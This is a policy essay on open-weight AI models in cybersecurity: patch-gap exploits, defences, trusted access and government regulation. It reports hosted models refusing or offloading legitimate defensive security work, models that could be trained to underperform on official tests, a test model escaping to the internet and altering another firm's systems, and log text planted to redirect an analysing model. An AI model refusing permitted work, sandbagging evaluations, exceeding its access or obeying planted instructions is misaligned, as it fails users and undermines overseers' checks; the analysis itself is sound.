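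The filters were working as intended. Two weeks before the incident, Anthropic admitted, in a statement quoted by The Stack, that it had set its classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Only requests that looked "very clearly safe" got through, and an attack log doesn't look that way. Routine work is also affected. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the AI educator Andrew Ng, says his team asked two hosted models to check its own open-source project for security flaws. One stopped early and the other tried to pass the job to a weaker model, so the team switched models.

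Hugging Face did not publish a check of GLM-5.2's accuracy. An attacker may also have planted text in the logs to redirect a model that reads them. CAISI found that publicly known attacks of this kind never succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model withstood more rounds of tailored attacks than other open models, but fewer than American closed ones. Investigators would therefore be wise to give such a model no passwords and no permission to change anything.

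GLM-5.2 also needs a server, which many victims of attacks do not have. One reader of the disclosure asked whether Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, would be enough for a smaller organisation. Nobody seems to have tested this. Sorting log entries can be split into short tasks, which probably suit a small model better than a long attack does, but a model that mistakes failures for successes could also misjudge what an intruder achieved. DeGrazia, who teaches a course on using local models in investigations, points out that local models have no rate limits and cost less for large volumes of data. She still advises investigators to use commercial models where they work better.

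### Do open models protect more than they endanger?

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the incident shows that defenders need open models. He told Fortune that attackers already use agents and ignore any guardrails, so defenders need the same abilities. He said open source is the fastest way to give them to everyone. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Delangue's business is built on open models. Delangue has also argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

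Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated. According to The Next Web, he said a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. He thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

Delangue's claim about millions of attacks is most plausible for shared software. If a developer uses an open model to find and fix a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits. Open tools for this work are appearing, including Cisco's Antares models, which search code for vulnerabilities. But an open model can't install the update, and a hospital with no spare staff gains little from being able to download the model. Even Hugging Face, with its own engineers and servers, finished its analysis only after the intruder had taken credentials.

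The incident is also poor evidence about the danger of open models, since the attacking models were closed. But it shows that hosted models' refusals can delay a defender without slowing the attacker. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London makes this point in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) and expects defenders' disadvantage to grow as open models improve. Hosts can reduce that disadvantage by finding out which of their customers are defenders, without anyone releasing more weights.

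### Trusted access to hosted models

By 21 July, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme. In August it split the programme, now called Daybreak, into "Blue" and "Red" tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November it added a restricted model that looks for exploitable flaws and develops fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within limits set by the researchers using it.

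Anthropic's scheme has had three tiers since October. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, which is the kind of work that hosted models refused to do for Hugging Face. Individuals can apply as well as companies. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions, which compare with running an open model as follows:

| | Large open model on the defender's machines | Anthropic's Defense Access |
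|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | None, if staff have already installed it | A target of two days |
| Proof of identity | None | Photo ID, or business registration for organisations |
| Refusals | Possible, but users can switch models | Fewer than usual, though some legitimate work may still be blocked |
| Where the evidence goes | Nowhere | To Anthropic, which normally has to retain it |
| Capability | Some months behind | Anthropic's most capable models |

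The Hugging Face compromise lasted from 11 to 13 July, so a company that applied for access on the first day and waited two days for an answer might have received it after the damage was done. In many companies, an administrator also has to switch on the access after approval. Defenders therefore need to join before an incident. Hugging Face likewise advises them to choose a local model, check it and have it ready beforehand.

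Some organisations will want both a hosted model, which is stronger, and a local one, which keeps evidence in-house and still works if a provider blocks the account. Anthropic exempts some customers from data retention and plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would remove part of the local model's advantage. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

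### When a fix reveals the flaw

Software developers often publish a security fix some time before users receive it, a delay known as the patch gap. This is dangerous because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw while most users are still running the old version.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues at Epoch AI (2026) tested how well an open model could exploit this gap. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. The model produced working exploits for all six versions they tried, at about $1,000 each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Users could have lost files or saved passwords just by opening a malicious web page.

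The $1,000 does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic test environment. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending, though the researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Nobody has published the same test with a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

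Mozilla had already moved to a faster release schedule in September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) lists the six versions, which were current between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla was releasing about one version a week, and the model still succeeded against each of the six.

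A simple calculation shows why weekly updates help but are not enough. Suppose a developer publishes fixes at random moments, ships each one in the next scheduled update, and every user installs it at once. If updates come every *T* days and an attacker needs *a* days to build an exploit, with *a* less than *T*, then

share of fixes exploitable before the update = 1 − *a* ÷ *T*

average time the attacker has = (*T* − *a*)² ÷ 2*T*

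| Time between updates | Share exploitable, attacker needs 48 hours | Share exploitable, attacker needs 12 hours | Average time the attacker has, after needing 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 93% | 98% | 12 days |
| One week | 71% | 93% | 1.8 days |
| One day | 0% | 50% | None |

Moving from monthly to weekly updates still lets attackers exploit most of the flaws being fixed, but it cuts the time they have to do so from 12 days to less than two. Real users don't all update at once, so the true exposure is longer.

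Ament and colleagues first recommend that developers keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it. They also recommend moving fixes from test versions to the main release faster, and not repairing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Mozilla already restricts access to reports of repaired security bugs until most users have the update, but the repaired code is still public because the project is open source.

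Closed source code offers less protection than it used to. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not available. Ament and colleagues expect open models to acquire this skill too, but have not tested them on it.

The programmes that find flaws for defenders increase the importance of the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation, because each fix may help attackers find the flaw it repairs. In *A year to fix security*, the software developer jyn argues that AI has made it feasible to find and fix flaws across the whole industry, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

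### Defences that work whatever the model

A defender rarely knows which model an attacker is using, or whether the attacker is using one. Hugging Face did not know when it published its account. Most useful defences work without this information because they act on the attack rather than on the software used to plan it.

Anthropic's security staff put faster patching first in their published advice, which daily.dev's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* summarises. They suggest using two public aids to decide what to patch first, a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used and a scoring system that estimates how likely each flaw is to be exploited. The catalogue can list a flaw only after somebody has exploited it. If a model needs less than two days to build an exploit, the first victims will get no warning from it, so an organisation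 should let software update itself wherever a faulty update would do limited harm. The staff also expect about ten times as many vulnerability reports, and smaller teams will struggle to read them all.

Strong authentication stops attacks that need no exploit. In the BOSSAI campaign, agents used a default password to get into a supplier of fire-dispatch technology. Anthropic's staff recommend credentials tied to hardware, so that a thief who copies a password or access key can't use it from another machine. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require companies in its Defense Access tier to use login methods that resist phishing and to stop using long-lived access keys.

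Network segmentation means dividing a network so that someone who takes over one machine can't easily reach the others. It works especially well against small models, which are worst at long tasks and at recovering when something fails. Each barrier adds a point where the agent can get stuck or be noticed. The intruder at Hugging Face got from one processing system into several groups of machines, and the company has since tightened the rules on what may run there. Removing old systems that nobody needs also helps, because it leaves attackers fewer machines to use.

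Older antivirus methods compare files with known malware, so they do badly if a model writes new code for each attack. Behaviour-based detection looks for unusual activity instead, such as an account that suddenly reads thousands of records or a web server that starts probing other machines on its network. Autonomous agents produce a lot of such activity. Hugging Face's monitoring system detected one by connecting several signals that might have meant little separately. Detection also needs someone to respond to it. The incident happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

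Defenders who run local models also have new servers to protect. Criminals look for model servers left open to the internet, so an organisation should keep all of its own off the public internet and require a login, including on test servers that staff have set up and forgotten.

### Why blocking AI providers does not help

A company can block connections to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers at its firewall. This would interrupt malware such as PROMPTSTEAL, which sent requests from the victim's computer to a model on Hugging Face's service. The block may also stop employees from pasting confidential documents into a chatbot.

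Blocking connections to AI providers at the firewall does nothing when the attacker runs the model on their own computer. Prompts and answers stay on that machine, and only the attack itself crosses the victim's network: login attempts, requests to a website, commands on a server. The block also fails if the attacker uses a hosted model from their own machine, because that traffic runs between the attacker and the provider, but the provider can then see it and close the account.

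Malware that contacts a model on a server the attacker controls would also get past the block, because that server's address would not be on any list of AI providers. It works better to let an important server connect only to a short list of approved addresses, because the firewall then stops both requests to unknown models and the transfer of stolen files to unknown destinations. Staff have to update the list whenever the server needs a new service, but the rule doesn't depend on recognising AI traffic. Blocking every AI provider would also deprive the company's own security team of hosted models.

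### Who can act within a few months?

If the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured holds, defenders who see what a new hosted model can do have roughly that long before anyone can download a similar one. Leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI models were only months from sharply accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

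A few months is enough for some organisations and far too short for others. Nobody has measured this across the economy, but the main obstacles are clear enough for a rough division:

| Organisation | Can it act within four to seven months? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Browser makers and large cloud services | Yes. They find flaws themselves and can send out updates automatically | Exploits may appear within days of a fix |
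| Large companies with security teams | Partly. They can fix their most exposed systems | Old software, testing and many suppliers |
| Volunteer open-source projects | Sometimes. They can change code quickly | Too few people to check a flood of reports |
| Small businesses, schools and local governments | Only where a supplier updates the software for them | No security staff |
| Hospitals and operators of industrial equipment | Rarely, for equipment that has to keep running | Downtime, safety checks and dependence on the manufacturer |

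Firefox is close to the best case because it updates itself, but Anthropic still found a median gap of 19 days when it studied the browser's patches. Companies typically take many weeks or months to repair a known flaw. An organisation at the slow end of that range could take the whole lag to finish a single round of updates, and would still be exposed to every flaw that became known in the meantime.

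Early access to a hosted model mostly helps the organisations at the top of the table. The hospital benefits only when a fix reaches its machines, and some may never get one. It can still move those machines to a separate part of the network, take them off the internet and restrict who may log in. These steps protect against flaws nobody has found yet, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for a patch or keep up with new models.

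Smaller organisations could also get help from organisations that already have the staff and access to the models. OpenAI plans to reach them through security contractors, industry bodies and programmes that the US cybersecurity agency supports, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Anthropic lets security firms use its models for clients, but each service needs a separate approval, which takes about a week. If a school hires a firm after a break-in and the firm doesn't yet have approval for that service, it may have to wait that long before using the models.

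## What can governments do about open-weight release?

Governments can regulate the companies that build models, the sites that distribute them and the firms that rent out servers, but they have very little control over a model that someone has already downloaded. Their options range from publishing test results to banning a release. Most existing rules don't cover small models, because they apply only to models much larger than a gaming graphics card can hold.

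### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, setting duties for all developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have additional, heavier duties, such as evaluating the model, reducing its risks and protecting it from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Unless their model has systemic risk, open-source developers are exempt from most of the ordinary duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

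The meaning of "open source" is debatable. De Gregorio points out that a strict definition, which requires the training data as well as the weights, would exclude most open-weight models, while a loose one could let risky models escape scrutiny. The Act is closer to the loose definition, since it requires public weights and information about the model's design and use, but not the training data. It also applies to foreign developers whenever they make a model available in the EU, for instance on Hugging Face.

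A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code focuses on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, because developers can hardly monitor open models after release.

The United States has no federal law on open weights, and successive administrations have favoured them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet but to watch for evidence of danger and be ready to act on it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged companies to release open models.

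In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the review covers only closed models, and that the framework explicitly says it should not be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models to the review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework in September.

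California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a report on a model's abilities and risks before they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Large developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights, a duty that has no purpose once they publish the weights.

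China's rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues note that they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. A Chinese company would therefore need no new permission for weights already online, but the draft could give Beijing influence over future releases.

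### Why small models fall below the thresholds

Legislators like to define powerful models by the computation that went into training them. A developer can estimate it with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Take a model with 27 billion parameters and suppose that its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

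6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

That is a little over half the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of California's. Two American proposals use similar thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, starts at 10²⁶ operations. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research.

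| Rule or proposal | Models it covers | The 27-billion-parameter example |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | 58% of the line |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | 6% of the line |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10²⁶ operations, including later training | 6% of the line |
| Anthropic's proposal | Above 10²⁵ operations, from developers with large revenue or research budgets | 58% of the line |
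| US voluntary framework | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities | Outside it, because the weights are public |

The developer would have to train the same model on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold, and on about 617 trillion to reach California's. Training a model with 40 billion parameters, roughly the most that a gaming card can hold, on the original 36 trillion tokens would take 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Small models will therefore stay below both thresholds unless developers pretrain them on far more text or use far more computation in post-training.

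Compute thresholds can also miss models that run on servers. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, and the formula counts the 40 billion. If its initial training used the same illustrative 36 trillion tokens, it would also have taken 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Zhipu's later training would add to that total, so the real figure may exceed the EU's threshold. But a model that matched Opus 4.6 at hacking could plausibly fall above or below it.

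The formula also leaves out the computation that went into any stronger model whose answers a developer uses as training data. Training on such answers is one reason small models have improved so quickly. De Gregorio objects that a rigid compute threshold catches harmless models that use compute wastefully, while missing dangerous ones that use it efficiently.

Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer knows before training starts whether the rules will apply, and the regulator doesn't need to test anything. They also exempt most universities and small companies, which rarely train anything so large. But as training methods improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 5.8 × 10²⁴, the figure for the small model,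 in about two years and seven months.

Anthropic expects this problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. The FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse, because the official in charge could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. EU law treats its 10²⁵ threshold only as a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, in principle including one that runs on a gaming PC.

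### Thresholds based on what a model can do

In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory capability-based rules that would require models to pass evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). De Gregorio wants to go further and apply controls to particular abilities, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, instead of to whole models. Either approach would cover a sufficiently dangerous small model but not a harmless large one.

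The weakness is that capability is hard to measure reliably. If a law set the threshold at 8 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would have fallen far below it at first in the tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute, and just above it after the changes to the harness. A developer who wants to stay below the threshold has an incentive to stop at the first result, so someone else would have to run the test or at least check the logs. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the official test, and users can improve a model after release.

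An agency could afford to run a standard test on every widely downloaded model, whatever its size, and save the expensive expert work for those with high scores. The Japanese institute's run cost an estimated $679, and a small model's would cost less. The wording of a threshold could, however, exclude open models. The American framework covers "state-of-the-art" models, a term nobody has clearly defined. If it means the best available at the time, an open model that stays a few months behind would never be covered.

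### Monitoring and public testing

A government's lightest option is to test models after release and publish the results. CAISI, AISI and Japan's institute already do this. An agency can test any downloadable model, including small ones, without the developer's permission, which matters when the developer is in another country. Özcan and colleagues want such institutes to agree on common tests and danger levels, since a model released in one country is available in all of them.

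Government testing of released models places no burden on researchers or companies, and it helps defenders judge how urgently to act. But the results arrive after the weights are public, when officials can no longer undo the release. CAISI, for example, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, and published it nine days later. Government institutes have also concentrated on large models, so a school or small business can learn little from their published results about what someone with a gaming PC could do to it.

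Members of Congress want to use publicity for a commercial purpose too. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These warnings may help companies choose a safe supplier, but they won't deter attackers, who may take a warning about a model's hacking ability as a recommendation.

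### Voluntary review

Under the American framework, a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the executive order expressly creates no licence or permit. MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, thinks companies have less choice than this suggests, because the administration could impose export controls if they refuse. Open models are exempt, which *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of small technology companies.

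A slow review would also hinder the administration's own aim of spreading American open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that he wanted the whole world to adopt them, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports.

The exemption saves open developers work, but it may not help them commercially. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source laboratories worried customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Because the framework is secret, companies that weren't at the briefing also can't prepare for a review they might face later.

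A voluntary review suits open weights better than the exemption implies. It takes place while the developer still has the only copy, the only time a warning can change what reaches the public. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 but never published its safety evaluation, which shows the weakness of leaving the matter to the company.

### Mandatory testing

MacCarthy argues that Congress should require testing for open and closed models alike. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the current framework, as Axios described it, that decision alone would exempt the newer model from review. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for testing all powerful models and wrote that open ones "potentially present a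 higher risk", according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This reply is weak because a closed model's host can watch for both. The opponents' objection, however, applies only to tests of how often a model refuses. A regulator could instead require the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Its result would remain informative after release, at least until someone improves the model.

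The FRONTIER Act is more limited. It counts publishing a frontier model's weights as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The developer would then have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before or when it releases the weights, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the very largest would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

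Very little of this would apply to small models. They fall below the compute threshold, and the bill defines catastrophic risk as requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The most likely harm from a small model is many modest break-ins. The BOSSAI operator reached about ten organisations, and a hundred people like him might do serious damage without any single incident coming close to meeting that definition.

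A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would also require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier laboratories. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a minimum that states can add to. The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, and is aimed at laws such as SB 53. Without that restriction, a state could extend its own law to small models.

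Capacity may limit mandatory testing more than the law does. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would evaluate every frontier model but could not block it, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, models could be released before their evaluations were finished. The institute was considering about five frontier laboratories, but Hugging Face already hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, by Özcan and colleagues' count. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and at that rate a single team could complete about 16 assessments a year. Any scheme that includes small models therefore needs the quick first test, or developers will face delays that only the largest can withstand.

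### Liability

A government can also let victims sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October that would make this easier. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want AI companies to owe a duty of care. Liability doesn't require a testing agency, and legislators can apply it to models of any size.

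It works badly for local models because victims seldom know which model an attacker used, or whether there was one. Suppose a break-in costs a company $10 million, investigators identify the model in 5% of such cases, and a court holds the developer responsible in 20% of those. The developer's expected bill is

$10 million × 5% × 20% = $100,000

or 1% of the harm. A developer in another country may not pay even that. A hosted model leaves records that make the first figure much higher, so the same law would press hardest on the companies that can already see and stop misuse.

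A vague duty, however, may frighten off responsible developers. De Gregorio argues that a standard of "reasonable care", which California's failed bill SB 1047 proposed, burdens open developers more because they can't see or control what users do. A large company can insure itself against the risk of a lawsuit, but a university laboratory may stop publishing. One remedy is a safe harbour, which protects developers from lawsuits if they meet set conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes one for open weights. De Gregorio would offer one to developers who test thoroughly and publish the results, which would at least give them a reason to look for problems.

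### Duties on platforms and cloud companies

MacCarthy's plan for enforcing a ban relies on the companies that host open models or rent out the servers to run them. He argues that people have to get an open model from a site such as Hugging Face, or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. His argument is largely right for big models but much less so for small ones.

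| Where a government can step in | Hosted model | Large open model | Small model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The download site | Not needed | Yes, until copies spread | Yes, until copies spread |
| The cloud company | Yes | Yes, if the user rents the server | No |
| The user's machine | Not needed | After a crime, with a warrant | After a crime, with a warrant |

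Someone who runs a small model locally needs a download site only once and doesn't need a cloud company. Small files also spread more easily. At 100 megabits a second, the 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B takes about half an hour to download, while the 433 GB package of GLM-5.2 takes nearly ten hours.

MacCarthy compares the objection that only criminals would keep banned models to the same argument about guns, and replies that gun bans have worked anyway. The comparison makes a model ban look more effective than it would be, because people can copy a model for free but can't copy a gun that way. His stronger argument is that a ban would push dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. Fewer people would then use the models and volunteers would improve them less, though a ban would not stop a skilled attacker.

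The duties also harm competition, because a large platform can employ people to check uploads, while a small one may close or move abroad. If a law made platforms responsible for every model, they would probably remove anything doubtful, including tools that defenders use. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could require platforms to withhold any model that a public body had found dangerous, show the test results next to the download button, and share lists of files to remove.

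### Export controls

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends a technology abroad. They can force a hosted model offline, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use the two models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched them off for everybody (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the directive less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called this volatility harmful to safety and governance worldwide.

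An order like that has no effect on weights that are already public. The Biden administration accepted this in January 2025, when its AI export rule covered some closed weights but left out published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later. An article on Just Security argues that controls on open models would not stop all access to them and would reduce US innovation and influence. It recommends judging each model's risk before deciding how to release it.

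Khawam thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One is the developer before publication, when it holds the only copy. Another, for large models, is the servers needed to run them. Small models have no equivalent to the second, since they run on gaming computers and nobody could license every one that already exists. Requiring a licence before publication would cover small models, but it would effectively ban open release for any developer who didn't get one, because nobody can publish a file to Americans only.

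### Bans above a capability level

The strictest option is to ban the release of open models above a certain level of danger. MacCarthy supports such a ban for models that fail a safety assessment but opposes a general ban on open models. SaferAI's Papadatos would also keep dangerous capabilities closed. The Senate negotiators' draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, whether open or closed.

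Some bills could effectively ban open-weight release without mentioning it. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their models. Developers can't do that to downloaded copies, so they could comply only by not publishing the weights. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model's release, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. An order issued after publication would bind the developer, but every downloaded copy would still work.

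Özcan and colleagues propose keeping most models fully open and restricting access to those above a danger threshold. Developers would give the weights of restricted models only to researchers whose identity they had verified, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with patients' data, or let those researchers use the models on a controlled server. This would preserve much of the research. But sharing the weights would create copies outside the developer's control, and one careless or dishonest recipient could make the restriction worthless, so the policy would also have to specify which models are too dangerous to share even with verified researchers.

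A ban would have the worst drawbacks of any option in every respect. Outside researchers could no longer examine or modify the strongest open models, which is how many of them study safeguards. Companies would lose a cheap alternative to hosted services. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access for that reason (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A firm that wanted to analyse a break-in without sending the evidence to anyone would have to use a weaker model. A ban based on a compute threshold would miss small models, and one based on a capability threshold would catch them only if the test were good.

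### Caution at home and releases abroad

The strongest argument for restriction is that a release is permanent. A government that waits too long can still approve a model later, while one that approves it too soon can't take it back. The argument has limits, which a rough calculation makes clear. Let *p* be the chance that further testing uncovers a good reason to keep the weights private, *H* the extra harm that publishing them would then do, *B* the monthly benefit of having the model and *m* the number of months' delay. Waiting is worthwhile when

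*p* × *H* > *B* × *m*

With invented figures of 2%, $500 million, $3 million and two months, the left side is $10 million and the right side $6 million, so the government should wait. But *H* is marginal risk, so it might be only $50 million if a similar open model is already available from another country. The left side then falls to $1 million, and the delay costs six times what it saves. Irreversibility is therefore a much stronger reason for caution about the first model to reach a dangerous level than about the fifth.

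A national restriction on open weights has little effect if comparable models are available from other countries. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese. If the US banned Google's small Gemma models, attackers could use Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. By contrast, a Chinese restriction on GLM-5.3 in August would have withheld exploit-writing ability that no other open model then had. The country with the leading open models can therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. That country is currently China, and Stanford's Graham Webster describes its rules as aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

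Hedlin concludes that the United States should build safer open models. The government would promise developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, for models that met performance and safety standards. A second Just Security article adds that if American developers stopped publishing, governments and universities around the world would build on Chinese models instead. Both may be right about influence. The safety benefit is less certain because it depends on removing a model's hacking ability or locking its safeguards in place, and nobody can yet do either reliably. Attackers could also still choose a less safe model.

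An agreement between the United States and China would do more than either could alone. MacCarthy and Hedlin both favour one. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more leverage if it made safety testing a condition of selling any model there. Hedlin thinks China would take American proposals more seriously if they also bound American open models. A narrow deal to test the strongest open models before publication, and to delay any that exceeded an agreed score, would avoid most of the problem of one side waiting while the other releases. The deal would need a capability threshold to include small models, and other countries with capable developers would have to join.

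Uren is more pessimistic. He expects everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argues that governments should put less into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems. The lag measurements support his view of where local models are heading, and patches and better passwords work against attackers whatever model they use. But delay can still be useful. In the same newsletter, Uren defends police operations against criminal networks that came back within three to six months, because each disruption used up the criminals' time and effort. Restricting Mythos Preview likewise gave defenders about five months to find and fix flaws. A government has only one chance to delay the release of each set of weights, though, while police can take down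 a rebuilt network again.

Governments also have to consider the defenders who would lose access under a ban. When the June directive took effect, Anthropic's customers everywhere lost two of the strongest models for finding and fixing flaws, though they had done nothing wrong. A hospital in Kenya or a software company in Brazil has no say in US or Chinese policy, and an open model on its own server is the only kind that neither government can switch off. Trusted-access programmes could replace some of what these organisations would lose, but only if governments let hosts admit foreign defenders and keep the service running when politics changes.
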